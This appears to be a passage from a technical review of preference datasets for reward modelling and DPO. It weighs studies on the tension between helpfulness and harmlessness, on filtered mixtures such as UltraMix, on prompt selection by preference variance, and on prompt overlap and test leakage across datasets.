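Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested a conflict between the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. They trained 54 small reward models on the helpful part, the harmless part or both. Of the test items that at least one of the two specialized models got right, the model trained on both got only 57% right on tests of helpfulness and 62% on tests of harmlessness.

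These figures exaggerate the damage. When the two specialized models disagree about a pair, one of them must be right, so the mixed model loses a point whenever it picks the wrong answer, even if the specialized model that picked the right one did so by accident. This probably happened often. The harmless-only model scored 18% on an easy test of chat responses where guessing gives 50%, so it had apparently learned to prefer the less helpful answer. The same preference would produce a good score on tests where the more appealing answer is wrong, and the model scored 64 to 74% on four of those.

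The mixed model scored within eight points of the helpful-only model on all 17 helpfulness tests, so adding the harmless data reduced its helpfulness scores little. On safety, it kept 84 to 87% of the correct answers on three tests of refusing, but only 33% and 43% on two others. HH-RLHF has almost three times as many helpfulness comparisons as red-teaming ones, which may explain why the mixed model followed the helpfulness data more often. Even when the mixed model ranked responses correctly, its scores were closer together than the specialized models' were, as one would expect if some of the labels were canceling out.

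Training on one aim after the other may cause less trouble. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained three models to be safe and then used DPO to make them more helpful. The models kept 94% of their safety gains, and 90% when the second round of training was stronger.

### Does UltraFeedback favor helpfulness over safety?

GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's responses on four aspects, which did not include safety. A response that refuses a dangerous request would probably score low on helpfulness and instruction following, so the binarized label might favor a response that complies.

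*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 workshop paper, looked for this by rescoring 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with two general reward models and the safety output of ArmoRM, a reward model that also rates individual qualities.

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, overall score | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM, safety score | 45.2% |

The paper interprets the labels as reflecting a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety rather than quality in general. Judges who cared more about safety would have chosen differently.

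But safety scores may not be informative for most of these pairs, because few of UltraFeedback's prompts concern safety. ArmoRM's safety output was trained on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset in which crowdworkers checked questions and answers for 14 categories of harm and marked more than half of them unsafe. If two responses summarize the same paragraph, neither is dangerous, so their safety scores will differ for reasons unrelated to harm, and agreement on such pairs should be about 50%.

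The result to explain is therefore the gap between 45.2% and 50%, not the much larger gap between the safety scorer and the other two. The smaller gap is 24 pairs out of 500, and a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

Djuhera and colleagues rated at least 95% of UltraFeedback's prompts as safe, which suggests that a value choice could explain only about half of the gap. Even if the safety scorer disagreed with every preference label on the other 5% of prompts, and agreed with half of the labels on the safe ones, overall agreement would be 47.5%. The rest of the gap could come from chance, from harmful answers to harmless questions, or from a bias in the scorer. For example, the scorer might favor short answers, while the chosen response in UltraFeedback is usually the longer one.

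Both readings may be partly right. UltraFeedback's labels probably do favor compliance in the few pairs that involve safety, but a random sample of 500 contains too few of those pairs to tell. Scoring only pairs with at least one harmful response would be a much better test. If the labels do make models less safe, the effect was too small to appear in Ivison and colleagues' 2024 comparison, where training on UltraFeedback left the safety score almost unchanged.

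## Can filtering or combining datasets beat the best single one?

Filtering can beat the best single dataset, usually by one or two points on a benchmark average, but pooling existing datasets unchanged rarely does. Training on a small, informative subset of one dataset sometimes beats training on all of it, though many tests of this don't include a random subset of the same size for comparison.

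### Six datasets in one reward model

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues tested simply combining datasets. They took some of the best datasets of each kind from their DPO comparison (UltraFeedback, Nectar, HelpSteer, HH-RLHF and StackExchange) and added PRM800k for mathematics. Training on this mix instead of UltraFeedback alone raised a 13-billion-parameter reward model's *RewardBench* score from 61.0 to 79.8, but hardly changed the score of a 70-billion-parameter model.

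After PPO, the mix produced the worse language model at both sizes. The first three columns of scores come from PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts. For the last column, the researchers added 20,000 math and 20,000 coding prompts, then randomly downsampled the combined set to UltraFeedback's size.

| Reward model and data | Grade-school mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 | Average | Average with added prompts |
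|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13 billion, six datasets | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70 billion, six datasets | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The smallest of these gaps, 0.6 points, is about as large as the difference between two identical PPO runs. But the mix had a lower average in all four comparisons, so it is unlikely to have helped.

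The mathematics scores are the most surprising, since PRM800k was included in the mix to improve them. The mix lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 6.5 points, which accounts for about half of the drop in its average score. It also raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points.

*RewardBench* is a poor measure of data quality because its scores depend on the reward model as well as the data. Adding the same five datasets raised the smaller model's score by 18.8 points and the larger model's by only 0.3. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the larger model had enough capacity to learn the noise in the StackExchange data, which would hurt it on the test's reasoning section, most of which is code.

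The test also measures how well a reward model ranks responses from many sources, a breadth that PPO may never use. PPO needs good scores only for the language model's own responses to the PPO prompts, and the UltraFeedback reward models had trained on most or all of those prompts. Adding mathematics and coding prompts should have helped the broader mix catch up, but the mix fell slightly further behind.

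### The UltraMix recipe

Djuhera and colleagues filtered before combining. They started from the five datasets in their comparison, with a language model's ratings of every prompt and scores from the reward model FsfairX for every response. They then built a mixture called UltraMix:

1. They kept a pair only if its prompt was rated good or excellent, its difficulty was above "very easy", and FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one.
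2. Within each dataset, they dropped the quarter of pairs whose chosen responses scored lowest. For the code pairs they kept only the top fifth, so that code would not dominate.
3. Where a prompt appeared more than once, they kept the copy with the highest-scoring chosen response. This left about 170,000 pairs.
4. They added 17,000 pairs to make up for skills that the filters had weakened. The main text describes these as mathematics and coding pairs, while the appendix describes them as high-scoring pairs from all five datasets.
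5. They added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high scores but only average prompts.

The percentile cutoff in the second step compares scores across prompts. Since FsfairX tends to give higher scores to responses to difficult, well-written prompts, the cutoff probably selects for certain kinds of prompts as well as better responses. That may be one reason the first version was short of information-seeking and reasoning prompts.

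The table gives the average over 14 benchmarks after DPO.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mixture | 272,898 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, second version | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 mixture, the best of the five original datasets, and beat it on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The first version led by only 0.20 points on Llama, where large gains on TruthfulQA and on BBH, a reasoning test, outweighed lower scores on nine of the 14 benchmarks. It did worse than the Tülu 3 mixture on two of the smaller models.

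The smaller dataset cut Llama's reported training time from 11 GPU hours to 8. Those figures exclude the compute used to rate more than 400,000 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter model, though developers who download the finished mixture don't have to repeat that work.

Llama improved on 13 of the 14 benchmarks after the last 3,000 pairs were added, even though they make up less than 2% of the data and add only about 24 training updates. But the added pairs can't explain all of the improvement, because the final version can't simply be the first version plus 20,000 pairs. According to the paper's breakdown by source, the number of pairs from the Tülu 3 mixture rose from about 116,000 to 154,000, while the number from UltraFeedback fell from about 25,500 to 8,400. Repeated removal of duplicates may have replaced some UltraFeedback pairs with Tülu 3 pairs that share their prompts.

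### Was the recipe tuned to its own test?

Djuhera and colleagues tuned their mixture, to some extent, to the benchmarks they used to evaluate it. The first version scored lower than the Tülu 3 mixture on coding and instruction following for both Llama and Qwen, and on competition mathematics for Llama. So they added pairs meant to improve those skills and ran the same 14 benchmarks again, without keeping any back for a final check.

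Choosing among only three versions is unlikely to have raised the scores much by luck, and scores also rose on tests that the additions did not target, such as graduate-level science questions. The researchers describe only the Llama and Qwen results as guiding the changes, so the six other models provide a partial check. UltraMix still won on those six, by 1.1 to 1.9 points, compared with 2.1 for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. Some tuning to Llama and Qwen could explain the smaller margins, but so might model size, since four of the six are much smaller than those two.

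The 14 benchmarks don't measure safety or the quality of open-ended chat, and the UltraMix recipe ignores the safety labels that the researchers collected. A safety test would be especially useful because most of UltraMix comes from the Tülu 3 mixture, whose labels favor answering some harmful requests.

### Which filter did the work?

Djuhera and colleagues also trained Llama and Qwen on versions that left out parts of the recipe. In separate runs, they applied the reward-order filter to each original dataset, keeping only pairs in which FsfairX agrees with the label.

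| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Five datasets, reward-order filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Five datasets, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix recipe without the reward-order filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Full UltraMix recipe | 56.04 | 62.05 |
| Tülu 3 mixture, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Tülu 3 mixture, reward-order filter only | 54.94 | 60.48 |

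Applying only the reward-order filter to the Tülu 3 mixture gave nearly half of UltraMix's gain on Llama and more than a third on Qwen, with no other datasets or task-based additions. The result also beat the first version of UltraMix on Llama and tied with it on Qwen. In the pooled data, however, every partial recipe did worse than the unfiltered Tülu 3 mixture. The researchers' conclusion that no single filter is enough, and that the benefit comes from combining filters, therefore holds for the pooled data but not for the Tülu 3 mixture on its own.

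About 81% of the final UltraMix comes from the Tülu 3 mixture, so it is closer to a filtered version of the best dataset than to an even mix of all five. The other four datasets and the remaining steps together add 1.1 points on Llama and 1.6 on Qwen.

The reward-order filter is simple to apply, and it raised the average score for each of the five original datasets on both models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. This is the most consistent result in the paper, and it makes the low score for the pooled data in the first row hard to explain. On competition mathematics, Llama scored 13.82 with the pooled data, lower than with any of the five filtered datasets separately (15.33 to 22.79). Either pooling did harm or the pooled version differed from the others in some way that the paper does not describe.

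The filter also brings in outside preferences. FsfairX was trained on several preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback, so keeping only pairs whose labels match its scores favors the preferences of those datasets' judges. Some of the benefit may come from this rather than from removing mislabeled pairs.

Another filter keeps only the pairs with the largest gap between the two scores. Djuhera and colleagues tried it on the single-turn part of HelpSteer3, where it lowered Llama's average by 1.08 points, while the reward-order filter raised it by 0.72. But the gap filter removed 60% of the pairs, so the drop may come from the smaller dataset. They also tested it on the UltraMix data, but that test can't be used to judge the filter because one column of its results is identical to the scores for the first version of UltraMix.

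### Choosing prompts by preference variance

A developer with one good dataset might do better by training on only part of it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, proposed a way to find the most useful prompts before anybody labels a response. The model to be trained writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. *Preference variance* measures how far the resulting comparisons are from an even split:

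$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\hat p_{ij}-\tfrac12\Big)^2, \qquad \hat p_{ij} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses (the researchers used five), and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that a judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$. If a prompt has two responses with equal scores, both probabilities are 0.5 and the variance is zero. If the scores differ by 1.39, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the variance is 0.3², or 0.09. The highest possible variance is 0.25.

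The variance is low when a user asks a chatbot whether it is an AI, because its responses are all much the same, but high when the user asks how to hack a computer, because it complies in some responses and refuses in others.

The researchers prove that a prompt with low variance can't change the model much. If $g$ is the size of the DPO update from a prompt, then

$$g \le C\cdot \text{PVar}(x)^{1/3}$$

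where $C$ depends on the model and the length of the responses. When every comparison is nearly even, the pushes towards and away from each response almost cancel. The cube root makes this a loose limit, since the variance has to fall to an eighth to halve it. It is also only an upper limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee a large update, let alone a useful one.

In the fairest test, Guo and colleagues trained each of two models on half of the prompts from either UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena. The half with the highest variance beat a random half in all four cases, by 0.2 to 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and by 1.2 to 2.4 on Arena-Hard. Each pair consisted of the model's own highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, so high-variance prompts also gave pairs with larger gaps in quality, which help DPO on their own.

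The headline result comes from UltraFeedback's original responses and labels. The paper calls these labels human, but they are GPT-4's.

| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Top tenth of prompts by variance | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| All prompts | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |

Training on the selected tenth of the prompts worked slightly better than training on all of them, but the experiment didn't include a random tenth for comparison. Perhaps any 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs would have been enough, and training on the full dataset just changed the model too much. The theory also offers limited support here, because it concerns responses that the model writes itself, and other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses.

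*AIR* found nearly the reverse: prompts whose responses scored about the same gave better results. But *AIR* compared responses from many models, while Guo and colleagues compared several responses from one model, and a single model's answers may not vary on the same prompts that strong and weak models disagree on. Still, neither result is a safe general rule for choosing prompts.

### Random subsets are hard to beat

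In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues compared picking pairs at random with another kind of selection. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They used *online DPO*, in which the model keeps writing new responses as it trains and a judge labels them. The non-random method selected the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the scores implied by the model's own probabilities.

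Careful selection gave no consistent advantage, and each cycle of selecting and training took about 20 times as long. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with either method beat its SFT version 50 to 60% of the time, as judged by a strong reward model. Using GPT-5 models as judges did not change the conclusion.

Careful selection did help in one case where training was unstable, Gemma 2B on the harmlessness prompts. With two of the judges, random selection lowered the model's average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 10 to 12 points, while careful selection left it almost unchanged. The random runs varied widely, and only some of them collapsed. With a weak judge, win rates could exceed 90% even as benchmark accuracy dropped by more than 10 points, so win rates alone would not have revealed the damage.

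Melikidze and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains over random pairing. This may be because their methods chose among responses from 30 models of very different quality, so a random pair could easily be a poor one. In the study by Oh and colleagues, the responses came from a single model and probably differed much less, so a random choice would lose little. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection method, and others might do better.

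Two smaller results also suggest that the exact choice of examples often matters little:

- *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports selecting under 2,000 responses for training. Changing the evaluator or its instructions left only 71 to 85% overlap with the original selection, but the trained model's scores barely moved. On one of the three tests they were already around 95%, which leaves little room for differences to appear.
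- *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) compares ways of picking 20 preference pairs from which a language model writes guiding principles. Random pairs gave the best average result, ahead of pairs chosen for high quality, low quality, or large or small gaps. The method doesn't train a model on the pairs, so it is only loosely comparable.

Selection can matter far more when it targets a known problem. For instance, reversing 1,000 LMArena votes about refusals greatly raised a reward model's safety score.

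### Different names, same prompts

Many mixtures reuse UltraFeedback. Djuhera and colleagues found so much of it in the Tülu 3 mixture that they needed a deduplication step. The ORPO mix draws heavily on datasets from Argilla, which published its own versions of UltraFeedback, so it may contain some of the same pairs. The six-dataset reward model mix also has overlapping data, because Nectar shares prompts with UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

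A prompt that appears more than once in the combined datasets gets extra weight in training. Its copies may also conflict, because two datasets can pair different responses to the same prompt or use different scores to decide which response is better. For UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues kept one copy of each prompt and argued that the differences between copies were mostly minor and stylistic. Their method only detects exact matches, so reworded copies would remain.

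Overlap also makes the shares by source misleading. Only 4.4% of the final UltraMix is listed as coming from UltraFeedback, but some of the 81% listed under the Tülu 3 mixture originally came from UltraFeedback.

Combining datasets can also leak test prompts into training. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a pool of preference pairs from several sources, including the original UltraFeedback, a binarized version of it, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. They set aside 24,806 pairs for the final evaluation but removed 2,245 of them, about 9%, because their prompts also appeared elsewhere in the pool. Only 121 of the removed pairs shared a prompt with the training set. The overlap could be far larger for someone who trained on one version of UltraFeedback and tested on another without such a check.

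About 89% of the pairs set aside came from the two versions of UltraFeedback. In an average that weighted the four datasets equally, UltraFeedback would make up half the result. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran an analysis that treats the two versions as one family.

Agreement between these studies also provides less independent support than you would expect from the number of dataset names, because the studies draw on UltraFeedback. The experiments on preference variance, random selection and response pairing all used its prompts for some or all of their results, and the reward model that filtered UltraMix was trained on its labels.
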